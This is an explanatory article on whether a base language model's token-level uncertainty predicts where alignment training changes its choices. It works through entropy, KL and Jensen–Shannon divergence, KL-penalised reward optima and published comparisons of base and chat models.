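# Does a language model's token-level uncertainty show where alignment changes its behaviour?

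## How a base model and its aligned version are compared token by token

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually many tens of thousands. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text to predict each next token, which yields a base model. They then train it further to behave as an assistant, which yields an aligned model. The aligned model answers questions instead of continuing them, keeps to a certain tone and format, and declines some requests.

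At most positions in a text, a base model and its aligned version give the highest probability to the same next token. Several research groups have found that the exceptions are mostly at positions where the base model was uncertain. Some methods already rely on this. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to steer a model while it generates text. The method assumes that misalignment is more likely at uncertain positions, and it intervenes wherever uncertainty passes a threshold. If this assumption holds in general, researchers could find where alignment changes behaviour by looking at the base model alone. Testing it requires care in choosing what to measure and on which text.

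### From base model to aligned model

A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes a distribution over next tokens for the prompt, a decoding procedure picks one of them, that token joins the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the lengthened text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The text before a given position, prompt included, is the prefix, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its prefix:

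$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the second stage of training, illustrates the effect of that stage with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, generates George W. Bush's name and then goes off topic, with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, an aligned model, generates Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

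Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in turning a base model into an aligned one. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses token by token. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes the prompt tokens, so the model learns to produce responses rather than prompts.

In preference training, annotators or another model pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these choices and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn a higher reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what a model saw in training, describes DPO as training the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Both methods use a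 signal about the whole response, which Lambert contrasts with the per-token updates of SFT.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces several answers to a problem with a known solution. A program marks each answer right or wrong, so no person needs to judge quality, and training makes the right answers more probable. The cycle then repeats, often many times over the same problems.

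A released model may have gone through all of these. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models in which the "Think" versions receive SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, while the "RL-Zero" versions go straight from the base model to RLVR. So the term "aligned model" covers models that have little in common in terms of values. A model that went from base to RLVR on mathematics alone has learned to get answers right but has not been trained to refuse anything. Comparing it with its base model can show where training changes token choices, but provides only weak evidence about safety.

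### One text, two models

The two responses in Lambert's example are identical up to and including "Bush", after which the base model continued with a comma and the aligned model with "was". Comparing the responses word by word after that point makes no sense, because each model is continuing a different text. The solution is to run both models over the same fixed text.

1. Take a prompt and a response to it.
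2. At the first position of the response, give both models the prompt and record the next-token distribution of each.
3. Compare the two distributions.
4. Append the token that actually stands in the response, whatever either model preferred, and repeat at the next position.

The fourth step keeps an early difference from carrying over into everything after it. Once "was" is in the prefix, the base model will probably also favour "the" and "president", so only one token counts as changed, even though the two responses had nothing more in common after that point when each model generated its own. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) uses this form of comparison, with a greedy response from the aligned model as the fixed text.

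Comparing the models token by token requires the full output probabilities of both, but companies often release only the finished model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open model, has no published base version. This research therefore relies on open model pairs and has little data on the strongest commercial systems. The two models must also share a vocabulary, which is rarely an obstacle because an aligned model inherits its base model's vocabulary. Even then, different tokens can spell the same text, so a change in tokens doesn't always change the text. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a decoder that inserts the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differ. Of the 9,472 insertions they examined, 373 changed the tokens but not the text.

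Aligned models take prompts in a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model's training data may have contained few of these markers. Zhang and colleagues gave both models the same templated prompt, which kept the input constant, and observed that the base model sometimes began its response by continuing the template. Some of a base model's uncertainty over the first tokens of a response may therefore come from the unfamiliar format rather than the question.

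### Who wrote the text

Researchers differ over which model should supply the response, and the choice affects the answer.

Lin and colleagues compare the two models on text written by the aligned model. So do Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Sparse but Critical*, a study of RLVR by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, and *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which replays an aligned model's reasoning under the base model. This design measures how far the base model's predictions would have to shift to produce the text the aligned model actually wrote. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, instead use text written by the base model and record which token the trained model would have preferred at each position. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) also measures disagreement on text from the base model.

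Text written by the base model shows where the aligned model would diverge but not how it would continue, so the later parts of a typical assistant response hardly appear in the sample. On text written by the aligned model, the base model has to predict phrasing it would seldom produce, and it may look uncertain for that reason alone. Meng and colleagues raise this concern about their own comparison with SFT, where the changed positions fell in regions of high base entropy, perhaps partly because SFT responses look more uncertain to the base model. A finding that changes fall where the base model is uncertain is therefore more convincing when it holds on both kinds of text. Base-written text is also closer to the hoped-for practical use, because someone with only the base model can search only that model's responses.

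### How to measure uncertainty and change

Write $x$ for the prefix at some position, $v$ for a token in the vocabulary, and $p_B(v\mid x)$ and $p_A(v\mid x)$ for the probabilities that the base model and the aligned model give to $v$. The uncertainty of the base model at that position is the entropy of its distribution:

$$H_B(x)=-\sum_{v}p_B(v\mid x)\,\log p_B(v\mid x)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely.

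Top-1 probability, $\max_v p_B(v\mid x)$, is a cruder measure than entropy because it ignores how the rest of the probability is spread. Some studies use it because it is simple. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the top-1 probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. If one token has 0.5 and five others have 0.1 each, the top-1 probability is still 0.5, but the entropy is 1.50. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization* prefers entropy to top-1 probability as the more principled measure. The two measures agree at the extremes. For example, when one token has nearly all the probability, top-1 probability is high and entropy is low.

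The aligned model's entropy, $H_A(x)$, is given by the same formula with $p_A$ in place of $p_B$. The two entropies can differ widely at the same position, so "the model was uncertain" is ambiguous unless it specifies which model. Alignment training tends to lower entropy. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured mean entropy over greedy responses to 200 questions for one chain of models, and found 1.175 nats for the base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. The base model may well have spread its probability over several tokens at a position where the aligned model, after training, is confident. The question here concerns $H_B$, the uncertainty before alignment. Observing a deployed assistant reveals only $H_A$, and results about one entropy do not transfer to the other.

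For the size of the change, the usual starting point is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the aligned distribution from the base distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_A\,\|\,p_B)=\sum_{v}p_A(v\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_A(v\mid x)}{p_B(v\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Exchanging $p_A$ and $p_B$ generally changes its value. The order also matters when choosing the text on which to compare the models. Meng and colleagues prove the standard identity that the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses equals the sum of the expected KL divergences at each position, provided that the prefixes come from the model named first.

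$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_A\,\|\,P_B)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P_A}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_A(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_B(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

If the text is sampled from the aligned model, the sum of the per-position divergences of the aligned model from the base model estimates the divergence between the two models over whole texts. On text written by the base model, each value is still a valid comparison at its own position, but the sum no longer estimates that overall divergence.

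The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes the direction by comparing each distribution with their average, $m=\tfrac12(p_A+p_B)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_A,p_B)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_A\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_B\,\|\,m)$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average. Meng and colleagues chose it for that reason and because it stays defined when they cut off the improbable tail of each distribution, as decoding software commonly does. KL divergence can become undefined after this cutoff, when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other allows.

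Base rank ignores the probabilities and keeps only their order. Let $a$ be the aligned model's most probable token. Its base rank is one plus the number of tokens that the base model considers more probable:

$$r(x)=1+\big|\{v: p_B(v\mid x)>p_B(a\mid x)\}\big|$$

Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the base model ranks the aligned model's token first, marginal if it ranks it second or third, and shifted if it ranks it lower. *Think Outside the Policy* also uses a cut-off of 3. Akgül and colleagues use 5, and call a changed top token "reranked" if it was already among the base model's five most probable. An aligned token ranked fourth therefore counts as shifted under the first two definitions but as reranked under the third.

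A rank or a mismatch also depends on which token one looks up. The formula above compares the two models' top choices. If one instead compares the aligned model's top choice with a token sampled from the base model, the two can differ even when the models' distributions are identical, because sampling can pick a less likely token. Zhang and colleagues found that under this definition the sampled token's probability predicts mismatches almost perfectly. They discount the result because sampling a low-probability token produces a mismatch almost by construction.

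All of these measures use the models' final output. The logit lens turns the activations of a middle layer into a next-token distribution, so the models can also be compared at that layer.

### An example with four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, A, B, C and D. At one position the base model gives them the probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10). Its entropy is 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four tokens. The aligned model gives (0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05): it has taken C, the base model's third choice, and made it the clear favourite. The KL divergence is

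$$0.05\log\tfrac{0.05}{0.40}+0.05\log\tfrac{0.05}{0.30}+0.85\log\tfrac{0.85}{0.20}+0.05\log\tfrac{0.05}{0.10}\approx 1.00$$

In the other direction, base from aligned, it would be 1.15. The aligned model's entropy here is 0.59, less than half the base model's, so someone looking only at the aligned model would be unlikely to pick this out as a very uncertain position.

At a second position the base model gives (0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01), an entropy of only 0.21. The aligned model gives (0.02, 0.96, 0.01, 0.01), so training has moved nearly all the probability from A to B. The KL divergence is 3.64, more than three times as large as at the first position, because B is now 48 times as probable. The table also includes two positions that training left almost unchanged, one where the base model is uncertain and one where it is confident.

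| Base model | Aligned distribution nearly the same | Aligned distribution changed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain: (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10), entropy 1.28 | (0.42, 0.29, 0.19, 0.10); KL 0.00, JS 0.00, base rank 1 | (0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05); KL 1.00, JS 0.24, base rank 3 |
| Confident: (0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01), entropy 0.21 | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01); KL 0.00, JS 0.00, base rank 1 | (0.02, 0.96, 0.01, 0.01); KL 3.64, JS 0.58, base rank 2 |

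The confident change is the largest in the table by either divergence, but its base rank is 2, so it does not count as shifted under a cut-off at rank 3. The same can happen with a full-sized vocabulary. When a base model gives 96% to one token, the next most likely token has rank 2 however small its probability, so training that moves it to first place overturns a confident prediction with little change in rank. The uncertain change has a base rank of 3, so the cut-off misses it too. Meng and colleagues treat a JS divergence above 0.1 as high, and both positions have changed by that standard.

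The base rank can stay at 1 even when alignment changes the distribution. If the aligned model's probabilities had been (0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02) against the uncertain base distribution, A would still be the top token and its base rank would be 1, although the KL divergence would be 0.55. Greedy decoding would pick A from both models at that position, but sampling would pick A far more often from the aligned one. The number of positions that a study reports as "changed" by alignment therefore depends on its measure, and so does any claim about how uncertain those positions were.

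### Three claims to test

The idea that uncertainty shows where alignment acts combines three claims, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for the others.

1. Most of the positions that alignment changes are positions where the base model was uncertain.
2. Most of the positions where the base model was uncertain are positions that alignment changes.
3. The changes that matter for values or safety are among those at uncertain positions.

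In a hypothetical text of 1,000 positions, the base model is uncertain at 200 and confident at 800. Alignment changes 50 positions, 45 of them uncertain and 5 confident. The first claim is true here, since 90% of the changes fall where the base model was uncertain, but the second is false because alignment left 155 of the 200 uncertain positions unchanged. A researcher who flagged every uncertain position as changed by alignment would be wrong more than three times out of four. Entropy would still help narrow the search for changes, because an uncertain position is 36 times as likely to have changed as a confident one.

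The third claim depends on what the changed tokens do, so counting them cannot settle it. The 45 changes at uncertain positions might be choices between "However" and "But", while the 5 at confident positions might include the token at which a response turns from compliance to refusal. A search guided by entropy would then find nine tenths of the changes but miss the one a safety researcher most wanted to find.

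## Why theory predicts most changes where the base model is unsure

Theory best supports the first of the three claims, that most changes fall at positions where the base model was uncertain. Alignment methods often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, so overturning a confident prediction incurs a large penalty. Training updates also tend to be small where the model is confident. Both arguments have exceptions, and safety training may be one of them. A more basic concern is that the same arithmetic applies to any small change to a model, including changes unrelated to alignment.

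### The reward needed to change the top token

RLHF usually includes a penalty on the model's KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose that the starting model is the base model and that each token $v$ at a position has its own reward $r(v)$. Training then seeks the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\sum_v p(v)\,r(v)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_B)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $Z=\sum_v p_B(v)\,e^{r(v)/\beta}$, this expression equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$, where

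$$p^*(v)=\frac{p_B(v)\,e^{r(v)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Since a KL divergence is never negative, the best distribution is $p^*$. Its probabilities are the base probabilities multiplied by $e^{r(v)/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one.

Let $p_1$ be the probability of the base model's favourite token and $p_2$ that of a rival. The rival overtakes the favourite only if

$$\frac{r_2-r_1}{\beta}>\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

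At the uncertain position of the four-token example, C becomes more likely than A once its reward advantage exceeds $\ln(0.40/0.20)=0.69$ times $\beta$. At the confident position, B's advantage must exceed $\ln(0.96/0.02)=3.87$ times $\beta$. If each has an advantage of exactly $\beta$, C rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and becomes the most likely token, while A falls to 0.30. B rises only from 0.02 to 0.05, and A still has 0.93.

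The threshold depends on the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, and entropy is an imperfect guide to that ratio. Low entropy does guarantee a high threshold, because if the most likely token has probability 0.96, any other token has at most 0.04. But the threshold can also be high when entropy is high. If the most likely token has probability 0.5 and 500 others have 0.001 each, the entropy is 3.8 nats, yet any of the others would need a reward advantage of $6.2\beta$ to overtake it. Even when two tokens are nearly tied, nothing changes unless their rewards differ. The argument therefore supports the claim that most changes occur where the base model is unsure, but not the claim that most uncertain positions change.

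The prediction also covers only the top token. At the confident position, an advantage of $3.5\beta$ for B would raise its probability from 0.02 to 0.40, but A would remain the top token at 0.58. The JS divergence would be 0.13, which is high by Meng and colleagues' standard. A study that measures divergence should therefore find more changes at confident positions than one that counts only changes in the top token.

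### When the reward is for a whole response

Most rewards arrive only at the end of a response. What matters for a token is then the responses it leads to. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, set out the known solution for this case. The best model multiplies each token's starting probability by the average of $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward of the whole response and the average runs over the ways the starting model would continue after that token:

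$$p^*(v\mid x)\;\propto\;p_B(v\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_{p_B}\!\left[e^{R/\beta}\mid x,v\right]$$

A related result concerns models trained on preferences. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that such a model can be read as a value function, which estimates the future reward available after each token. Let $V(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p_B}[e^{R/\beta}\mid x]$ be the value of a prefix. For the best model, and a reward that comes only at the end,

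$$\beta\log\frac{p^*(v\mid x)}{p_B(v\mid x)}=V(x,v)-V(x)$$

A token gains probability if it raises the expected quality of the response and loses probability if it lowers it. Two tokens that lead to equally good responses keep the same probability ratio, however uncertain the base model was between them. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO in this token-by-token form, so this account applies even though DPO learns from comparisons of whole responses. It describes the ideal result of training, which a real training run only approximates.

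With the right-or-wrong rewards of RLVR, the formula gives a strict condition. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let $q(v)$ be the chance that the base model would reach a correct answer after token $v$. The multiplier for $v$ is then $1+q(v)(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. The ratio of a better token's multiplier to a worse one's is always below the ratio of their success rates, no matter how weak the penalty. A rival can overtake the favourite only if

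$$\frac{q_2}{q_1}>\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

C must be more than twice as likely as A to lead to a correct answer at the uncertain position, while B must be more than 48 times as likely as A at the confident one. The second condition can be met only if the base model would succeed less than about 2% of the time after choosing A. This kind of training, under a KL penalty, should therefore overturn a confident prediction only where that prediction almost always leads to a wrong answer.

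The starting model in these formulas has often already gone through SFT. In that case, the argument applies to the SFT model's uncertainty, which may differ from $H_B$.

### Why confident predictions usually receive small updates

The second argument looks at the steps of training instead of its endpoint. A language model computes a score called a logit, $z_v$, for every token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The softmax Jacobian is the table of how strongly each probability responds to each logit:

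$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j}=p_i(\delta_{ij}-p_j)$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, which approaches zero as one token's probability approaches 1. In the example, the trace is 0.70 at the uncertain position and 0.08 at the confident one. Raising C's logit by 0.1 at the first position adds about 0.016 to its probability, while the same increase in B's logit at the second adds about 0.002. The two arguments are closely related, because multiplying a probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same as adding $r/\beta$ to its logit.

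Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, use this property to explain why safety training might leave most of a refusal unchanged. They assume that, beyond some point in each response in the training data, the base model gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. They call this autoregressive consistency. Their argument has four steps.

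1. At such positions the squared entries of the softmax Jacobian add up to less than $2\epsilon$, because their sum cannot exceed the trace.
2. If the logits respond to the model's weights with a strength of at most $C$, the next-token distribution responds to the weights with a strength below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.
3. For both SFT and DPO, late positions therefore contribute little to the first update.
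4. The same holds over many updates if certain derivatives stay bounded and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is small enough. The distributions at late positions then stay close to those of the base model.

The first two steps depend only on confidence, so they apply to a confident position anywhere in a text. But the last step limits the learning rate in inverse proportion to the number of updates, which caps how far training can move the model in total. The conclusion that late positions change little follows partly from this cap.

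Lyu and colleagues also tested their assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, and treat the result as evidence for a weaker version of the assumption. But at a probability of 0.5 the bound in the first step is 1, which no softmax Jacobian can exceed, so the proof is informative only where the base model is close to certain.

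Such positions are common, at least in reasoning text. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that just over half the tokens in models' step-by-step reasoning had an entropy below 0.01 nats under the model that wrote them. At that entropy, the alternatives to the most likely token have a combined probability of at most about 0.13%.

Reinforcement learning usually works on-policy, training on text the model has just generated, so an alternative that the model never samples can't earn a reward. If sixteen sampled answers all reached the uncertain position in the example, the chance that none of them chose C would be 3%, compared with 72% for B at the confident position. Sampling an unlikely token produces a large push on the logits, but averaged over the model's samples, the push is still larger where the model is unsure. For a reward signal of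 fixed size, the mean squared length of the push is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, which is the trace of the Jacobian.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a gradient analysis in which updates concentrate on low-probability tokens. Average updates at confident positions can still be small, because a model samples unlikely tokens mostly at positions where it is uncertain. But a low-probability token can also appear at a confident position, where it can receive one of the largest updates.

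### When training overturns a confident prediction

In SFT the target token $y$ comes from the training data, so the model's distribution $p$ may give it a low probability. The loss is $-\log p(y)$, and its gradient with respect to the logits is $p-e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 for the target and zeros elsewhere. The length of this gradient depends on the target as well as the distribution.

| Base model | Target token | Length of gradient |
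|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | A, probability 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Uncertain | C, probability 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Confident | A, probability 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Confident | B, probability 0.02 | 1.37 |

The largest gradient in the table is at the confident position. Differentiating the logarithm divides by the target's probability, here 0.02, which cancels the effect of the small Jacobian. The proof by Lyu and colleagues includes the same division, but it has little effect there because they assume the target's probability is above $1-\epsilon$. Their result therefore covers confident positions where the base model already prefers the target, which have the least to change.

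Entropy cannot distinguish the last two rows of the table because it doesn't depend on the target token. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) makes this point about methods that weight training tokens by entropy alone, and proposes using both entropy and target probability. How often SFT overturns confident predictions depends on how often its data contain tokens to which the base model gave very low probability. The SFT changes that Meng and colleagues found were mostly at positions where the base model's entropy was high, so large gradients at confident positions were evidently not the main source of those changes.

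A large reward gap has a similar effect. The confident prediction in the example changes once B's reward advantage exceeds $3.87\beta$, which is 0.39 when $\beta=0.1$ and 0.04 when $\beta=0.01$. Without a KL penalty, there is no threshold. In the experiments in *Sparse but Critical*, DAPO, an RLVR method with no KL penalty, changed some confident predictions, while the more constrained SimpleRL mostly changed uncertain ones. The two methods also differ in clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

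Both exceptions could apply to safety training. Its data contain refusals of requests that a base model might confidently comply with, and its reward can differ greatly between refusing and complying. The general prediction would hold if the base model is unsure whether to comply, but not if it is nearly certain to. In that case, the change might occur in the first few tokens of the response, where much of the effect of safety training seems to be.

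### Would any small change to a model look the same?

The Jacobian argument applies to any change in the logits, whether or not alignment caused it. Any such change most easily replaces the top token where two tokens are nearly tied for first. Finding that alignment changes mostly uncertain positions could therefore reflect a general property of language models rather than anything specific to alignment.

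*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) studies changes to models that are not aimed at altering their behaviour. Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models, by compressing them with various methods or adding random noise to their weights, and compared them with the originals using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Felicio proved that the top token at a position can change only if the total variation there is at least half the gap between the two highest probabilities. In the four-token example, this minimum is 0.05 at the uncertain position and 0.47 at the confident one. In the experiments, the number of positions close to a tie and the average total variation together predicted how many top tokens changed, typically to within 10%. For the same total variation, random noise changed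 about as many top tokens as compression did. Felicio did not test fine-tuning and warns against assuming that the pattern carries over to it.

When two tokens are nearly tied, the model's choice between them can change even if its weights don't. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) ran requests alone and in batches with others, which alters the order of the arithmetic and so the rounding errors. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed. In four of the five models, the alternative was one of the two leading tokens in at least 94% of cases. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that such numerical noise noticeably shifts probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but shifts those near 0 or 1 much less.

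Rounding errors are tiny compared with alignment training, so comparing separately trained models is a more demanding test. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared small base models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models agreed closely on very predictable tokens and less on the rest, though agreement hardly varied among tokens to which they gave less than a 50% probability. Even without alignment training, the models differed least where they were most confident.

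Model size produces a similar pattern. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, both trained to imitate a larger model. Their top choices differed on 11% of 7.6 million tokens written by the 32-billion-parameter model. A third model judged that just under half of these differences changed the meaning or reasoning of the sentence. The small model's entropy at those tokens was on average 3.8 times its entropy elsewhere. This comparison is close to the control needed to test the objection, except that both models had already been post-trained.

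*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* is harder to interpret. It compares a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with a reasoning model of 8 billion, so the models differ in both size and training. Its main measure of disagreement is cross-entropy, which equals the base model's entropy plus the KL divergence of the base distribution from the reasoning model's. Some of the overlap it finds between disagreement and uncertainty therefore follows from how it measures disagreement.

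Engineers use uncertainty to decide when a small model needs help from a larger one. In *Speculative Decoding with Big Little Decoder* (2023), the small model generates text until its top-1 probability falls below a threshold, and the large model then supplies the next token. *TokenRouter* (2026), a system for running several models together, supports a similar method that hands over high-entropy tokens. These methods would save little computation if small and large models disagreed at random positions. But the Big Little Decoder also has the large model review earlier tokens, which it can undo, because a small model can be confidently wrong. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the small models tested on short answers gave every token a probability above 0.999, whether the answer was right or wrong. Confident disagreements therefore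 also occur between models of different sizes, so finding a few after alignment would not by itself distinguish alignment from a change in model size.

No published comparison of a base model with its aligned version appears to include a matching control for token choices. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) has a design that could be adapted, although it examines changes in weights. It compares alignment training with random noise and with fine-tuning on material such as encyclopedia text and code. Even there, a fair match was hard to define, because with the number of training tokens held equal, SFT took about 2.6 times as many steps as the runs on code.

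For token choices, researchers could alter copies of a base model with noise or unrelated text until they differ from it as much as the aligned model does, then compare the base entropy at the changed positions. If alignment produced a larger share of changes at confident positions than the controls did, the excess would be specific to alignment. The direction of the changes could also differ even if the positions were the same. In Felicio's experiments, compression widened the gap between the two leading tokens about as often as it narrowed it, whereas alignment should push repeatedly towards the tokens that earn reward. The base model's entropy is the same in both cases, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether compression or alignment produced a change.

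## Comparing released chat models with their base models

Released chat models largely support the prediction that alignment changes the top token mostly where the base model was unsure, but the connection is loose. In one comparison, a threshold on the base model's confidence found most of the strongly changed positions, but around half of the positions it flagged had probably not shifted. Part of the pattern would also appear with any text that the base model had to predict. Most of the evidence comes from two studies: Lin and colleagues counted how often the base and chat models' choices differ, and Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, also looked at the base model's uncertainty.

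### How often the choices differ

Lin and colleagues assembled 1,000 prompts, 800 ordinary and 200 harmful. For each prompt, they took the aligned model's greedy response and looked up each token's rank in the base model's distribution. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, which went through SFT and RLHF, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first, 14.5% second or third (marginal positions), and 7.8% lower (shifted positions). They also tested two models aligned by SFT alone: Vicuna-7B, which starts from Llama-2, and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Across the three pairs, they put the shifted share at 5–7%, though their conclusion gives 5–8%.

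Most factual content was at unshifted positions. In a response about the Chihuahua, for example, the base model's top choices already included the breed's name and details of its weight and length. The tokens that shifted most often were greetings ("Thank", "Hello"), openings of lists ("Here", "1"), connectives ("However", "Instead"), the beginnings of apologies and refusals ("sorry", "cannot"), and "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", which tends to introduce a closing reminder. Lin and colleagues describe these tokens as mostly stylistic.

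This kind of count gives every token the same weight, but a single token can reverse an answer. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B-Instruct said no. The base model, prompted with a few example conversations, correctly gave the new name as Meta.

The differences also shrank as the response went on. The KL divergence fell with position, and the base model's probability for the aligned model's token rose, in places to nearly 1. Soon after the fifth token, the base model's average rank for that token dropped below 5. A single token at rank 4,000 would add 4 to an average over 1,000 responses, so after the opening the aligned model can seldom have chosen a token that the base model ranked very low.

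Lin and colleagues reported rank, KL divergence and the probability of the aligned token, but not entropy or top-1 probability, so their measures do not show whether the base model was uncertain. A base model that gave the aligned model's token a probability of 0.02 might have spread the rest over fifty alternatives or put 0.96 on a single other token. The study found that strong changes are few and come mostly early, which is compatible with the idea that uncertainty shows where they occur but does not test it.

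### The effect of the prompt

The two models received different prompts. Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-chat its official template, including a system prompt, placed before the user's question, with standing instructions to be helpful, honest and safe. The base model got only the question under a plain heading. The measured differences therefore combine the effects of training and the system prompt. These effects are hardest to separate for safety disclaimers, because the instruction to be safe nearly amounts to a request for them.

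A prompt alone can change a base model's responses a great deal. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions and three example conversations in the style of an assistant. Language models graded the responses on a scale from 1 to 5. With the plain template, Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 overall and 1.57 for safety. With the longer prompt, it averaged 4.33 overall and 4.29 for safety. The chat version averaged 4.47 and 5.00.

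If the base model had received this longer prompt in the token comparison, fewer positions would probably have shifted, especially near the start. The base model would probably also have been less uncertain there, because the examples show what kind of text should follow. The number of shifted positions and $H_B$ therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

### Bringing in the base model's confidence

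Fei and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models and recorded the base model's top-1 probability at each position. They compared Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B with their aligned versions. The text was again the aligned model's response, to 200 questions each from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and the prompts Lin and colleagues had assembled. They kept the same cut-off, counting a position as shifted when the base rank is worse than third.

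Disagreement rose as the base model's confidence fell. For Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, the two models chose different top tokens at more than 90% of the positions where the base model's top-1 probability was below 0.1. Only 11% of all positions had a probability below 0.5, but these included over 80% of the shifted ones, at least seven times as many as a random selection of the same size would include.

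This is the most direct evidence for chat models that strong changes occur mainly where the base model is unsure. Fei and colleagues report that disagreement also rises with uncertainty for the other model families and tasks. But they report the threshold's performance only once, apparently for Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, and the same threshold may not work as well elsewhere.

Some indirect evidence of how much it varies comes from the decoding method that Fei and colleagues built on this result. In this method, a small aligned model supplies a word wherever the base model's top-1 probability falls below a threshold. On general instructions, the small model supplied 5.5% of the tokens with Gemma-2, 15.7% with Llama-2 and 17.9% with OLMo. These shares are not strictly comparable, because the thresholds were chosen to suit each family and both models wrote parts of the text. Still, the threefold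 range suggests that a threshold tuned on one base model would flag far too many or too few positions in another.

The base model's low confidence also doesn't show which token the aligned model would choose. At a shifted position, the aligned model's token is by definition not among the base model's three most likely tokens. Fei and colleagues checked whether a smaller aligned model from the same family could supply it. For Llama-2 and Gemma-2, the large aligned model's token was among the small one's top three at between 58% and 88% of shifted positions, with the highest agreement on mathematics. For OLMo, it was only 38% to 47%. So a small aligned model can often substitute for a large one, but not in every family.

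### What the threshold would find in a 300-token answer

The published figures allow an estimate of how useful a confidence threshold would be on a typical answer. In a 300-token response, a threshold that flags 11% of positions would flag 33. Fei and colleagues don't report how many positions shift, but a rate of 6%, the middle of the 5–7% range from Lin and colleagues, would give 18 shifted positions. If the threshold finds 80% of these, it catches about 14 and misses about 4, and the other 19 flags are false.

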